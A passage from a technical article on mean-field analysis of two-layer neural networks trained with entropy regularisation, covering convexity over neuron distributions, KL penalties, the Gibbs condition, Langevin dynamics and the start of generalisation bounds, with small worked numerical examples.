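# Mean-field analysis of two-layer neural networks trained with entropy regularisation: what it says about generalisation

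## Two-layer networks, test error and penalties

Mean-field analysis describes a neural network by the probability distribution of its neurons instead of by a list of its weights. The name comes from physics, where a mean-field model replaces the pull of many separate particles with their average effect. Several groups developed the idea for networks with one hidden layer, including Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*. Much of the later work adds random noise to the training, which has the same effect as an entropy penalty on the distribution. With that penalty, theorists can start from a network's training data and derive a bound on its errors on new data. These proofs do not cover practical networks, which have many more layers.

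### The network and its errors

A two-layer network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, feeds it to m hidden neurons and averages what they return:

f(x) = (1/m) · [h(θ₁, x) + … + h(θₘ, x)]

Every neuron uses the same function h but has its own weights θ. A common choice is h(θ, x) = a · max(0, w·x), where θ consists of the number a and the vector w. The function max(0, z) is called ReLU. Many of the theorems need a smooth, bounded h, such as one built from the hyperbolic tangent, but ReLU is easier to compute by hand.

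Training uses n examples, each an input x with a correct answer y. The training loss is the average error over these examples, measured here by the squared difference between f(x) and y. The test error is the expected loss on a new example from the same source, though in classification it may instead mean the share of new examples that the network gets wrong. The generalisation gap is this expected loss minus the training loss.

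Suppose the correct answer is y = |x| for a single number x, and new inputs are equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. The training set has only two examples, x = 1 with y = 1 and x = 2 with y = 2. Networks A and B have two neurons each. Network A has a = 1 and w = 1 in both neurons, so its output is max(0, x). Network B has a = 2 in both neurons, with w = 1 in one and w = −1 in the other, so its output is |x|. Both have a training loss of zero. On new inputs Network B is always right, but Network A returns 0 at −1 and −2, so its test loss is (1 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.25. The generalisation gap is therefore 1.25 for Network A and 0 for Network B, although the two networks are the same size.

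### Why counting weights gives no useful bound

The classical way to bound the gap is to measure the richness of the whole class of networks. For classifiers, the VC dimension measures this as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the VC dimension of ReLU networks with W weights and L layers is at most of order W·L·log W. Up to constants and logarithms, the gap in misclassification rate is then at most the square root of the VC dimension divided by n. A two-layer network has roughly m·d weights. With d = 100 and m = 10,000 that makes a million, so with 50,000 examples the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible misclassification rate. The bound becomes infinite as m goes to infinity, which is the limit that mean-field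 analysis starts from.

Sharper counting would not help. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) constructed a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights that can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with the true labels and with random ones. A two-layer network with 512 hidden neurons and about 1.2 million weights reached 100% training accuracy and 50.5% test accuracy on the true labels. On random labels it reached 99.3% training accuracy and 10.6% test accuracy, which is about chance. For Inception, a deep convolutional network, the gap between training and test accuracy grew from about 14 percentage points to about 90. A bound on this gap that depends only on the architecture and n must hold for both sets of labels, so for Inception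 it cannot fall below about 90 points, however well the network does with the true labels.

Another problem with counting weights is that test error can fall as hidden neurons are added, while any bound based on the count rises, as *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out. In more recent measurements in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the VC dimension likewise grew steeply with network size, while a measure of effective dimension fell and was about a thousand times smaller. An older alternative is to base the bound on the size of the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the classical theorem in which that size, rather than the number of weights, controls how many examples a network needs. Mean-field bounds are similar, but replace the size of a single weight vector with a distance between distributions.

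### Why training the weights directly is a non-convex problem

A function is convex if its value halfway between any two points is never more than the average of its values at those points. Gradient descent on a convex function cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the best one. The loss of a two-layer network is not a convex function of its weights, as Network B shows. Swapping its two neurons leaves the output unchanged, so the training loss is still zero. Halfway between the original weights and the swapped ones, both neurons have w = 0 and the network returns 0 everywhere, so the training loss is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, but it would have to be zero if the loss were convex.

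*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) shows that bad local minima exist for simple networks with between 6 and 20 neurons. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) shows that adding one or two neurons can turn certain symmetric families of these minima into saddle points, from which gradient descent can escape. This result covers only those families, so it does not provide a general guarantee.

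The swap suggests where to find it. Since the order of the neurons makes no difference to the output, all that matters is how they are distributed. Let μ be a probability distribution over the weights θ, and define

f_μ(x) = ∫ h(θ, x) μ(dθ)

A network with m neurons is the special case in which μ puts mass 1/m on each of θ₁, …, θₘ, and an infinitely wide network can have any μ. The output is linear in μ, so the usual losses are convex in μ even though they are not convex in the weights.

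### The two penalties and KL divergence

The ridge penalty is r times the average squared length of a neuron's weights. In gradient descent it becomes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The penalty can be lower for the worse network. In the small example, the average squared length is 2 for Network A, which is wrong on negative inputs, and 5 for Network B. Zhang and colleagues also found that weight decay made almost no difference to their two-layer network (50.4% test accuracy with it, 50.5% without). A penalty gives a guarantee only if the bound depends on the penalty's strength.

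The entropy penalty is λ∫μ log μ, where μ is now the density of the distribution and λ is what physicists would call the temperature. The penalty grows as the neurons bunch together. For a single weight spread evenly over an interval, the integral is 0 if the interval has length 1, 2.3 if it has length 0.1 and 4.6 if it has length 0.01. For a single point it is infinite. A network with finitely many neurons is a set of points, so the penalty cannot apply to it directly. It applies to the distribution from which the neurons are randomly drawn. Training implements it by adding Gaussian noise to the weights at every step, with variance proportional to λ. The entropy penalty alone would push the neurons apart for ever, but the ridge penalty prevents this.

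Together the two penalties are smallest at one particular distribution, the Gaussian ν = N(0, (λ/2r)I), known as the prior. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far μ is from it:

KL(μ‖ν) = ∫ log(μ/ν) dμ

The KL divergence KL(μ‖ν) is zero when μ = ν and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. If μ and ν are one-dimensional Gaussians, where μ has mean b and standard deviation s, and ν has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, then KL(μ‖ν) = log(σ/s) + (s² + b²)/(2σ²) − 1/2. Setting λ = 0.02 and r = 0.01 gives a prior with standard deviation 1.

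| Distribution of the weight | Ridge penalty | Entropy penalty | Sum | KL to the prior | λ × KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, s.d. 1 (the prior) | 0.0100 | −0.0284 | −0.0184 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean 2, s.d. 1 | 0.0500 | −0.0284 | 0.0216 | 2.00 | 0.0400 |
| Mean 0, s.d. 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0177 | 0.0178 | 1.81 | 0.0362 |
| Mean 0, s.d. 2 | 0.0400 | −0.0422 | −0.0022 | 0.81 | 0.0161 |

In every row the sum of the penalties exceeds the prior's sum by exactly λ times the KL divergence. The same holds in any dimension and for any μ with a density, so training with both penalties means minimising the regularised objective

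L(μ) + λKL(μ‖ν)

where L(μ) is the training loss. The table also shows the two ways to pay: by moving the neurons away from zero, or by squeezing them together. A network that has learned something specific about the data usually does both.

The papers use different notation. *Feature learning via mean-field Langevin dynamics*, by Suzuki, Wu and colleagues, writes the same integral with the two arguments of the KL divergence in the opposite order. In Mei and colleagues' work and in *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu, 2024), λ is the strength of the ridge penalty and the temperature is 1/β.

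There is some direct evidence, from small synthetic problems, that the entropy term helps generalisation. In *Particle Dual Averaging* (2020), a two-layer network of 200 neurons fitted 15 points on a line, and the entropy penalty gave a smoother curve that did not pass through every noisy point. The paper also compared test error with the ridge penalty fixed at 0.01 for both methods. Adding an entropy term of 0.0005 gave lower test error than plain stochastic gradient descent as the labels became noisier.

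### Two ways to scale a wide network

The factor 1/m in front of the sum determines how a wide network learns, because it sets how far each neuron has to move. Suppose training has to change the output by an amount of order 1, and each neuron moves a distance δ in a helpful direction. With the factor 1/m, the m neurons together change the output by about m · (1/m) · δ = δ, so each has to move a distance of order 1. With the factor 1/√m, the change is about √m · δ, so a distance of about 1/√m is enough, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons.

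Over such a short distance, h is almost linear in θ. The nonlinear part of the change is of order √m · δ² = 1/√m, which vanishes as the network widens. The trained network is then approximately the starting network plus a sum of the neurons' movements, each multiplied by the gradient of h at that neuron's random starting point. Those gradients never change, so the network becomes a kernel method, a predictor that is linear in fixed features. Its kernel is the neural tangent kernel, and this behaviour is usually called lazy training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that a two-layer network becomes lazy whenever m times the prefactor goes to infinity, provided that the neurons' outputs average to zero at the start. A prefactor of 1/m is the critical case, in which the neurons keep moving at any width and the features can adapt to the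 data.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks*, cover both scalings with one prefactor, α/m, where α = 1 gives the mean-field network and α = √m the kernel one. Noise and weight decay can carry single neurons far from where they started, however large α is. They proved that the distribution of neurons nevertheless stays close to its starting point, with a KL divergence that shrinks like 1/α² once α is large enough. The penalty λKL(μ‖ν) therefore also measures how far a network has left the kernel regime.

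Leaving the lazy regime does not always improve test error. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks for images got worse as they became lazy, and so did a two-layer ReLU network learning a three-neuron target in 100 dimensions. But Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, found that fully connected networks generally did better in the lazy regime, and only the convolutional ones did better outside it. The strongest theoretical case for letting neurons move is a target that depends on a few directions of the input. For a target that depends on one direction, *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective* (2024) proves that the match between the network's kernel and the target is at most of order 1/√d at the start, and that training raises it to a constant that does not shrink with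 d.

### The four errors in a complete guarantee

A theorem about the minimiser of the regularised objective is not yet a theorem about a network on a computer. Call that minimiser μ̂. It is unique, as Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, note, because the entropy term is strictly convex. Pick any other distribution μ° to compare it with, ideally one that fits the data well and lies close to the prior. Since μ̂ minimises the objective and a KL divergence is never negative,

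L(μ̂) ≤ L(μ°) + λKL(μ°‖ν)

Adding what separates μ̂ from the trained network gives

test loss ≤ L(μ°) + λKL(μ°‖ν) + generalisation gap of μ̂ + stopping error + width error

The term λKL(μ°‖ν) is the bias from the penalty, meaning the increase in training loss from keeping the neurons near the prior. If the best comparison in the one-dimensional table were the Gaussian with mean 2, the bias would be at most 0.04. The generalisation gap arises because μ̂ depends on n particular examples. The stopping error is the difference in test loss between an infinitely wide network trained for a finite time and μ̂. For convenience, it also includes the error from taking steps of finite size. The width error is the difference between a network of m neurons and the infinitely wide network it approximates.

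Not every analysis includes all of these terms. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the classical approach as taking the optimisation error to be zero and trading off only the statistical error against how well the class can approximate the target. Suzuki and colleagues point out that earlier mean-field results on the XOR problem, a standard test case, assumed infinite training time, while their own bound for classification accounts for finite time, finite steps and finite width. *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP* (2026) also splits the error into four parts, but its fourth is the remainder left by a sparse approximation of the neuron distribution, so its terms do not all match those above.

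The review by Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, gives the typical form of the last two errors, measured as a KL divergence per neuron. One part falls exponentially with training time and the other like 1/m. The exponential rate, the bias and the known bounds on the gap all depend on λ. A smaller λ lowers the bias but worsens the other bounds.

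## Writing training as a convex problem over distributions of neurons

A few lines are enough to prove that the training loss is convex in μ. Let ℓ(f, y) be the loss on one example, so that the training loss is

L(μ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f_μ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Take two distributions μ₀ and μ₁ with outputs f₀ and f₁, and a number s between 0 and 1. The mixture μₛ = (1 − s)μ₀ + sμ₁ has a share 1 − s of its neurons from μ₀ and a share s from μ₁, so its output is (1 − s)f₀(x) + sf₁(x). If ℓ is convex in its first argument, the mixture's loss on each example is at most the same blend of the two losses. Averaging over the examples gives

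L(μₛ) ≤ (1 − s)L(μ₀) + sL(μ₁)

The proof uses nothing about h, so it holds for ReLU neurons as well as for smooth ones. It does need a convex loss. The squared and logistic losses are convex, but the misclassification rate is not. For the squared loss there is an exact formula:

L(μₛ) = (1 − s)L(μ₀) + sL(μ₁) − s(1 − s) · (1/n) Σᵢ (f₀(xᵢ) − f₁(xᵢ))²

The last term vanishes when the two distributions give the same outputs on every training example. The loss is then linear along the line segment between them, however different their neurons are.

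Networks A and B show how mixing distributions differs from averaging weights. Both fit the two training examples exactly. Network A has (a, w) = (1, 1) in both neurons, and Network B has (2, 1) and (2, −1). Averaging their weights neuron by neuron gives (1.5, 1) and (1.5, 0). The output is then 0.75x for positive x, and the training loss rises from zero to 2.5 × 0.25² = 0.156. Mixing the two distributions in equal shares gives a network of four neurons: (1, 1) twice, (2, 1) and (2, −1). Its output is the average of the outputs of A and B, so its training loss is still zero.

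The loss also rose halfway through swapping the two neurons of Network B, but the distribution μ is the same before and after the swap, so interpolating between the two distributions changes nothing.

Searching over all distributions is a larger problem than searching over m neurons, but the best m-neuron network is not much worse than the best distribution. If we draw m neurons independently from μ, the network's expected training loss under the squared loss is exactly L(μ) plus 1/m times the variance of h(θ, xᵢ) under μ, averaged over the examples. At least one draw has a loss no higher than this expectation, so if |h| ≤ 1, some network of 1,000 neurons has a training loss of at most L(μ) + 0.001. Mei and colleagues proved a bound of this form, K/m, for the squared loss. The bound does not show whether training finds those neurons.

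### Who set the problem up this way

The convexity was known before the mean-field papers, and Mei and colleagues trace it to work from 1996 and 2006. In 2018 four groups connected it to how people train networks. Mei and colleagues showed that stochastic gradient descent on a wide network follows a differential equation for μ. They also showed that, with noise and weight decay, the solution converges to the minimiser of a penalised squared loss.

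Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, treated the neurons as interacting particles and wrote the squared loss as a quadratic function of their distribution. They also calculated how far a finite-width network fluctuates around the infinite-width limit, using formal asymptotic arguments rather than complete proofs. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, proved a law of large numbers in which the distribution of the neurons converges to a non-random limit as the width and the number of training steps grow together. They compared the trained output weights at four widths on MNIST, and the histograms for 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 neurons were nearly identical.

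These two papers and most of Mei and colleagues' examples concern training without an entropy penalty. So does Chizat and Bach's *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (2018), which allows any smooth convex loss. They proved that if gradient descent on an infinitely wide network converges, its limit is a global minimiser, provided that the neurons start sufficiently spread out and h scales suitably with the weights. The general entropy-regularised problem comes from *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* by Hu, Ren, Šiška and Szpruch (2019). They extended the noisy case from the squared loss to general smooth convex losses, as Mei and colleagues had conjectured was possible.

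### The ridge penalty alone leaves many minimisers

The ridge penalty r∫|θ|² μ(dθ) is linear in μ, so adding it to L(μ) keeps the problem convex. But a linear term adds no curvature, so there may be several minimisers. With the squared loss, any two minimisers must give the same outputs on the training examples, because otherwise, by the exact formula above, their mixture would have a lower objective value than either. They can still differ in their neurons and in their outputs on new inputs.

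The problem with these two training examples can be solved by hand. Let b be the average of a · max(0, w) over the neurons, so that the output is bx for positive x and the training loss is 2.5(1 − b)². Since a² + w² is at least 2aw, with equality only when a = w, the ridge penalty is at least 2rb. Minimising 2.5(1 − b)² + 2rb gives b = 1 − 0.4r, which is 0.996 when r = 0.01. Every distribution with a = w ≥ 0 and an average w² of 0.996 is a minimiser. For example, all the neurons can be at a = w = 0.998, or half can be at zero and half at a = w = 1.411. These distributions are all concentrated on the half-line a = w ≥ 0, which has no area in the plane of possible weights, so none of them has a density.

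Any minimiser can be exchanged for one with at most n + 2 distinct neurons. The n outputs on the training examples and the average squared length are n + 1 averages over μ, so by Carathéodory's theorem some choice of at most n + 2 neurons, with suitable shares, reproduces them all exactly. To get sparse solutions, Chizat and Bach use a related penalty, the total variation norm, which for a network penalises the absolute size of each neuron's output weight. The ridge penalty has a similar effect on ReLU neurons, since multiplying a by a positive factor and dividing w by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, and the smallest penalty over all such rescalings is 2r|a||w|.

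### Entropy makes the minimiser unique

The entropy penalty is strictly convex, so there is at most one minimiser. Any minimiser has a density, because the penalty is infinite for any distribution without one. If h is bounded, a minimiser exists only when r > 0, since only the ridge penalty stops the neurons spreading out indefinitely.

The density of the prior shows why the two penalties add up to λKL(μ‖ν) plus a constant. Let D be the number of weights in a neuron. The logarithm of the density of the prior ν = N(0, (λ/2r)I) is

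log ν(θ) = −(r/λ)|θ|² − (D/2) log(πλ/r)

Substituting this into λKL(μ‖ν) = λ∫μ log μ − λ∫μ log ν gives

λKL(μ‖ν) = λ∫μ log μ + r∫|θ|² μ(dθ) + (λD/2) log(πλ/r)

The last term does not depend on μ. With λ = 0.02, r = 0.01 and D = 1, the constant is 0.0184, the fixed difference in the table of one-dimensional Gaussians. Tzen and Raginsky (2020) give the same identity in *A Mean-Field Theory of Lazy Training in Two-Layer Neural Nets* and point out that the KL form, unlike the plain sum of penalties, can never make the objective negative.

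The identity also separates the roles of the two regularisation strengths. The ratio λ/2r sets the prior, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from it, so doubling both λ and r leaves the prior unchanged and doubles the penalty. The limit as λ goes to zero depends on whether the prior or r is held fixed. Hu and colleagues fix the prior, so both penalties vanish together and any limit of the minimisers minimises the training loss alone. If r is fixed instead, the ridge penalty remains and the prior shrinks to a point.

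### The first variation and the Gibbs condition

An ordinary function has a zero gradient at its minimum. The matching condition for a function of μ uses the first variation. Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, defines it by moving a small share ε of the mass from μ to another distribution η. The first variation of L at μ is the function V_μ(θ) for which

L((1 − ε)μ + εη) − L(μ) ≈ ε ∫ V_μ(θ) (η − μ)(dθ)

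for small ε. Adding a constant to V_μ changes nothing, because η and μ have the same total mass. For the squared loss, differentiating gives

V_μ(θ) = (2/n) Σᵢ (f_μ(xᵢ) − yᵢ) · h(θ, xᵢ)

The first variation of the loss is negative at θ where a new neuron would, on balance, reduce the errors. The first variation of the ridge penalty is r|θ|², and that of the entropy penalty is λ log μ(θ), up to a constant.

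At the minimiser μ̂ the three terms must add up to the same number at every θ. If they did not, moving a little mass from where the sum is high to where it is low would reduce the objective. No region can be empty either, since the slope of z log z at zero is minus infinity and the first bit of mass placed there would always pay for itself. Solving for the density gives

μ̂(θ) = (1/Z) · exp(−(V_μ̂(θ) + r|θ|²)/λ)

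where Z makes the total mass 1. The condition is self-consistent, meaning that μ̂ appears on both sides. Putting any other μ on the right-hand side gives another distribution, the Gibbs distribution of μ, and the minimiser is the distribution that equals its own Gibbs distribution.

Any solution of this equation is the minimiser. A convex loss lies above its tangents, so L(μ) − L(μ̂) is at least ∫V_μ̂ (μ − μ̂)(dθ). Adding the penalties and replacing V_μ̂ + r|θ|² by −λ log μ̂ gives

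[L(μ) + λKL(μ‖ν)] − [L(μ̂) + λKL(μ̂‖ν)] ≥ λKL(μ‖μ̂)

for every μ. Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, compare this inequality to the quadratic growth of an ordinary strongly convex function, with the KL divergence in place of a squared distance. A distribution whose objective is within 0.001 of the minimum has a KL divergence of at most 0.05 from μ̂ when λ = 0.02, but the same excess allows a KL divergence of 5 when λ = 0.0002.

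The Gibbs condition has an explicit solution for the two training examples. If the current slope is b, the first variation of the loss is −5(1 − b) · a · max(0, w). Neurons with w < 0 keep the shape of the prior. Those with w > 0 follow half of a two-dimensional Gaussian in which a and w have correlation κ = 5(1 − b)/2r. Averaging a · max(0, w) over this distribution must return the slope b, which leaves one equation for κ:

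(λ/2r) · κ / [(1 − κ²)(1 + √(1 − κ²))] = 1 − 0.4rκ

As κ goes from 0 to 1, the left side rises from zero to infinity and the right side falls slightly, so the equation has exactly one solution. The table gives this solution for r = 0.01 at three temperatures.

| λ | S.d. of the prior | κ | Share of neurons with w > 0 | Their r.m.s. distance from the line a = w | Output at x = 1 | KL to the prior | λ × KL |
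|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.744 | 60% | 0.76 | 0.9970 | 0.52 | 0.0104 |
| 0.002 | 0.32 | 0.961 | 78% | 0.23 | 0.9962 | 8.7 | 0.0175 |
| 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 91% | 0.07 | 0.9960 | 97 | 0.0195 |

As λ falls, the neurons gather around the half-line where all the ridge-only minimisers lie. In the limit only one of those minimisers remains, in which a = w and w follows the positive half of a bell curve. The fit to the training data hardly changes from row to row. At all three temperatures the network returns 0 for every negative input, like Network A, because the output weights of neurons with w < 0 average to zero. A unique minimiser can therefore still have a test loss of about 1.25.

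### Why noise produces the entropy penalty

The link between the noise and the entropy penalty starts from the update rule. One step of noisy gradient descent with step size η is

θⱼ ← θⱼ − η∇(V_μ(θⱼ) + r|θⱼ|²) + √(2ηλ) · ξⱼ

where μ is the current distribution of the neurons and ξⱼ is a fresh standard Gaussian vector. The gradient of V_μ at θⱼ is m times the ordinary gradient of the training loss with respect to θⱼ. The rule is therefore the usual one with weight decay and noise, except that the learning rate grows in proportion to the width.

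To see what a step does to μ, follow the average of a smooth function φ(θ) over the neurons. The gradient part changes φ by −η∇φ · ∇(V_μ + r|θ|²). The noise has mean zero, so its first-order effect averages out, but its second-order effect is ηλΔφ, where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives. Integrating by parts and letting η go to zero gives the Fokker–Planck equation

∂μ/∂t = ∇·(μ∇(V_μ + r|θ|²)) + λΔμ

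This is the equation of the mean-field Langevin dynamics, the infinite-width, continuous-time limit of the training rule. Since ∇μ = μ∇log μ, the noise term λΔμ equals ∇·(μ∇(λ log μ)), and so

∂μ/∂t = ∇·(μ∇(V_μ + r|θ|² + λ log μ))

The sum in the inner brackets is the first variation of the regularised objective, including the entropy penalty. Adding random noise to the neurons therefore changes their distribution exactly as a deterministic drift from denser regions to sparser ones would.

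Training the network without data gives a simple check. Each weight then follows θ ← (1 − 2ηr)θ + √(2ηλ)ξ, and its variance settles at λ/(2r(1 − ηr)), which approaches the prior variance λ/(2r) as the step size η shrinks. With λ = 0.02, r = 0.01 and η = 1, the variance is 1.01 instead of 1 because the step size is finite.

The equation describes steepest descent on the objective when the distance between distributions is the Wasserstein distance. Its square is the smallest average squared distance that the neurons must travel to turn one distribution into the other. As Mei and colleagues explain, over a short time τ the new distribution approximately minimises the sum of the objective and 1/(2τ) times the squared Wasserstein distance from the old one. Neurons therefore move continuously. Without noise, while the neurons occupy two separate regions, the share in each cannot change.

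The convexity proof used mixtures, where mass disappears from one place and reappears in another, but training moves neurons along paths. Chizat distinguishes convexity along mixtures from convexity along these movements, called displacement convexity. The loss is convex only along mixtures. Averaging the weights of Networks A and B moved neurons, and the loss rose along the way. Convexity in μ alone therefore does not guarantee that training reaches the minimum.

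With noise, the missing step is short. Along the Fokker–Planck equation the regularised objective falls at the rate

∫ |∇(V_μ + r|θ|² + λ log μ)|² μ(dθ)

The objective stops decreasing only where this integral is zero. Because noise spreads the neurons over the whole space, the sum in brackets must then be constant everywhere. This is the Gibbs condition, and only the minimiser satisfies it. Mei and colleagues used this argument to prove convergence for the squared loss, and Hu and colleagues did so for general convex losses. Neither proof gives a useful convergence rate when λ is small. Without noise, the gradient needs to vanish only where there are neurons, which allows stationary points that are not minimisers.

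The table translates the symbols used in the main papers. When a paper defines the loss as half the squared error, both penalties must be doubled to match an L(μ) without the factor of one half.

| Work | Loss | Its symbol for λ | Its symbol for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | Half the squared error | 1/β | λ/2 |
| Tzen and Raginsky | Half the squared error | τ/β | 1/(2β) |
| Hu and colleagues, standard Gaussian prior | Convex | σ²/2 | σ²/4 |
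| Nitanda and colleagues | Convex | λ | λ′ |
| Chizat | Convex, with any ridge penalty included | τ | No separate symbol |
| *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective* | Half the squared error, or another convex loss | λ | λλ_w/2 for hidden weights |

### Solving for the output weights exactly

Many networks train an output weight a as well as the hidden weights w, so that h(θ, x) = a · g(w, x). A second formulation removes a from the problem. Let μ now be the distribution of the hidden weights only, and let a(w) be the output weight of the neurons at w. Put a ridge penalty of strength c on the output weights:

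(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + c∫a(w)² μ(dw), where f(x) = ∫a(w)g(w, x) μ(dw)

For a fixed μ this is ordinary ridge regression. Setting the derivative with respect to a(w) to zero gives a(w) = Σᵢ αᵢ g(w, xᵢ), with αᵢ = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/(nc). Let K_μ be the n × n matrix with entries ∫g(w, xᵢ)g(w, xⱼ) μ(dw). The outputs on the training examples are then K_μα, so ncα = y − K_μα, and therefore α = (K_μ + ncI)⁻¹y. At this solution the squared loss is nc²|α|² and the penalty is c · αᵀK_μα. Their sum simplifies to

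c · yᵀ(K_μ + ncI)⁻¹y

The earlier convexity proof no longer applies, because a(w) now depends on μ and the output is not linear in μ. The matrix K_μ is linear in μ, though, and for any positive definite matrix M

yᵀM⁻¹y = max over u of (2uᵀy − uᵀMu)

For each fixed u the right-hand side is linear in M, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. The reduced objective is therefore convex in the distribution of the hidden weights. *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective* proves this for any convex loss. It describes solving exactly for the output layer as the limit in which that layer trains much faster than the hidden one.

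Suppose a share p of the neurons has w = 1 and the rest have w = −1, with g(w, x) = max(0, wx) and the same two training examples. Then yᵀ(K_μ + 2cI)⁻¹y = 5/(5p + 2c), and with c = 0.1 the reduced objective is 0.5/(5p + 0.2). This equals 2.5 at p = 0, 0.185 at p = 1/2 and 0.096 at p = 1. The value at p = 1/2 is far below 1.298, the average of the values at p = 0 and p = 1.

The first variation of the reduced objective is −c · a(w)². Extra neurons help most where the solved output weight is largest, whatever its sign. In the example with p = 1/2, the output weight is 1.85 at w = 1 and zero at w = −1, so moving mass towards w = 1 lowers the objective at a rate of 0.343. After adding λKL(μ‖ν), now for the hidden weights alone, the Gibbs condition becomes

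μ̂(w) ∝ ν(w) · exp(c · a(w)²/λ)

In this form, training the hidden layer amounts to choosing a kernel. The paper's results on learning target functions that depend on a few input directions build on this.

### Which networks satisfy the assumptions

Convexity, the KL identity and the reduced ridge problem hold for unbounded and non-smooth neurons, as long as the integrals are finite. The convergence proofs need stronger assumptions. Mei and colleagues assume a bounded activation and bounded labels, and assume extra smoothness for the noisy case. Hu and colleagues require an infinitely differentiable, bounded activation with bounded first and second derivatives. Nitanda and colleagues also assume smooth, bounded neurons.

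In the example with two training points, the neurons are drawn from the prior before training, so the output is zero and the first variation of the loss is −5a · max(0, w). For λ = 0.02 and r = 0.01, the Gibbs density would be proportional to exp((5aw − 0.01(a² + w²))/0.02) where w > 0. This grows without limit along the line a = w, so the Gibbs distribution does not exist. The minimiser exists, as the table shows, but Nitanda and colleagues and Chizat compare the network at every moment with its own Gibbs distribution in their convergence proofs. Those proofs therefore do not cover training that starts from this prior.

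| Neuron | Loss convex in μ | Gibbs distribution always exists | Smooth and bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(w·x), output weight fixed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a · tanh(w·x) | Yes | Yes | No |
| max(0, w·x), output weight fixed | Yes | Yes | No |
| a · max(0, w·x) | Yes | No | No |

In the second and third rows, the neuron's output grows only linearly with its weights, so the quadratic ridge penalty exceeds it when the weights are large enough. The theorems still do not apply directly, because a · tanh(w·x) is unbounded in a, and ReLU is both unbounded and not differentiable at zero.

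There are three ways to avoid the difficulty caused by a trainable output weight. Some papers fix the weight, and Hu and colleagues pass it through a smooth bounded function. The third way is to solve for the weight exactly, which works if the hidden part g is bounded. If |g| ≤ 1 and every label is at most Y in absolute value, then |a(w)| ≤ Y/c, because setting all output weights to zero gives a loss of at most Y². The exponent in the Gibbs condition is then at most Y²/(cλ). A ReLU hidden layer is still excluded because it is unbounded.

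The results without noise allow other kinds of neurons but guarantee less. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos need a bounded, twice differentiable activation but let the output weights grow. Their theorem describes a fixed length of training and does not show that the network reaches a minimum. Chizat and Bach cover ReLU networks, but they assume that training converges and give no rate.

The formulation usually doesn't cover deeper networks, because their output is not linear in the distribution of neurons in an earlier, shared layer. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden describe an exception, a network that averages many separate deep sub-networks. Each θ then contains all the weights of one sub-network, and the convexity proof applies unchanged.

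## Bounding the gap between training and test error

Suppose that λ is fixed and that training has found μ̂, the distribution of neurons that exactly minimises the regularised objective. We can compute its training loss L(μ̂) but not its test loss L̄(μ̂). If we had chosen the distribution before seeing the data, the two losses would differ only by sampling error of order 1/√n, which would average to zero. But training fits μ̂ to these n examples, so L(μ̂) underestimates L̄(μ̂) on average.

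There are two main ways to bound the gap between training and test error. A complexity argument bounds the gap simultaneously for every distribution that training could have produced. A stability argument bounds it by showing that μ̂ would hardly change if one training example were different.

The same numbers apply to both. The labels are y = ±1, the loss is the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), every neuron has |h| ≤ 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000. Under the prior, the network outputs zero for every input, as it does for tanh(w·x) neurons with Gaussian weights.

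### How far the minimiser can be from the prior

Since μ̂ minimises the objective, it does at least as well as the prior, whose own KL divergence is zero:

λKL(μ̂‖ν) ≤ L(μ̂) + λKL(μ̂‖ν) ≤ L(ν)

So KL(μ̂‖ν) is at most L(ν)/λ. A network that always outputs zero has a logistic loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693 whatever the labels are, so the bound is 0.693/0.1 = 6.93. An output between −1 and 1 has a logistic loss of at least log(1 + 1/e) ≈ 0.313, so the bound tightens to (0.693 − 0.313)/0.1 = 3.8.

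This limit is often very loose. In the earlier problem with two training points, L(ν) is 2.5, so λ = 0.02 gives a limit of 125. The actual KL divergence was 0.52. It helps to compare μ̂ with a better distribution than the prior. For any μ°, the same argument gives

KL(μ̂‖ν) ≤ KL(μ°‖ν) + L(μ°)/λ

If μ° fits the training data perfectly, the last term vanishes and the bound no longer depends on λ. In the two-point problem, the minimiser at λ = 0.02 fits almost perfectly, so it can serve as μ°. With the same prior and λ = 0.001, the KL divergence is at most about 0.54, whereas L(ν)/λ is 2,500.

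### The complexity of a KL ball

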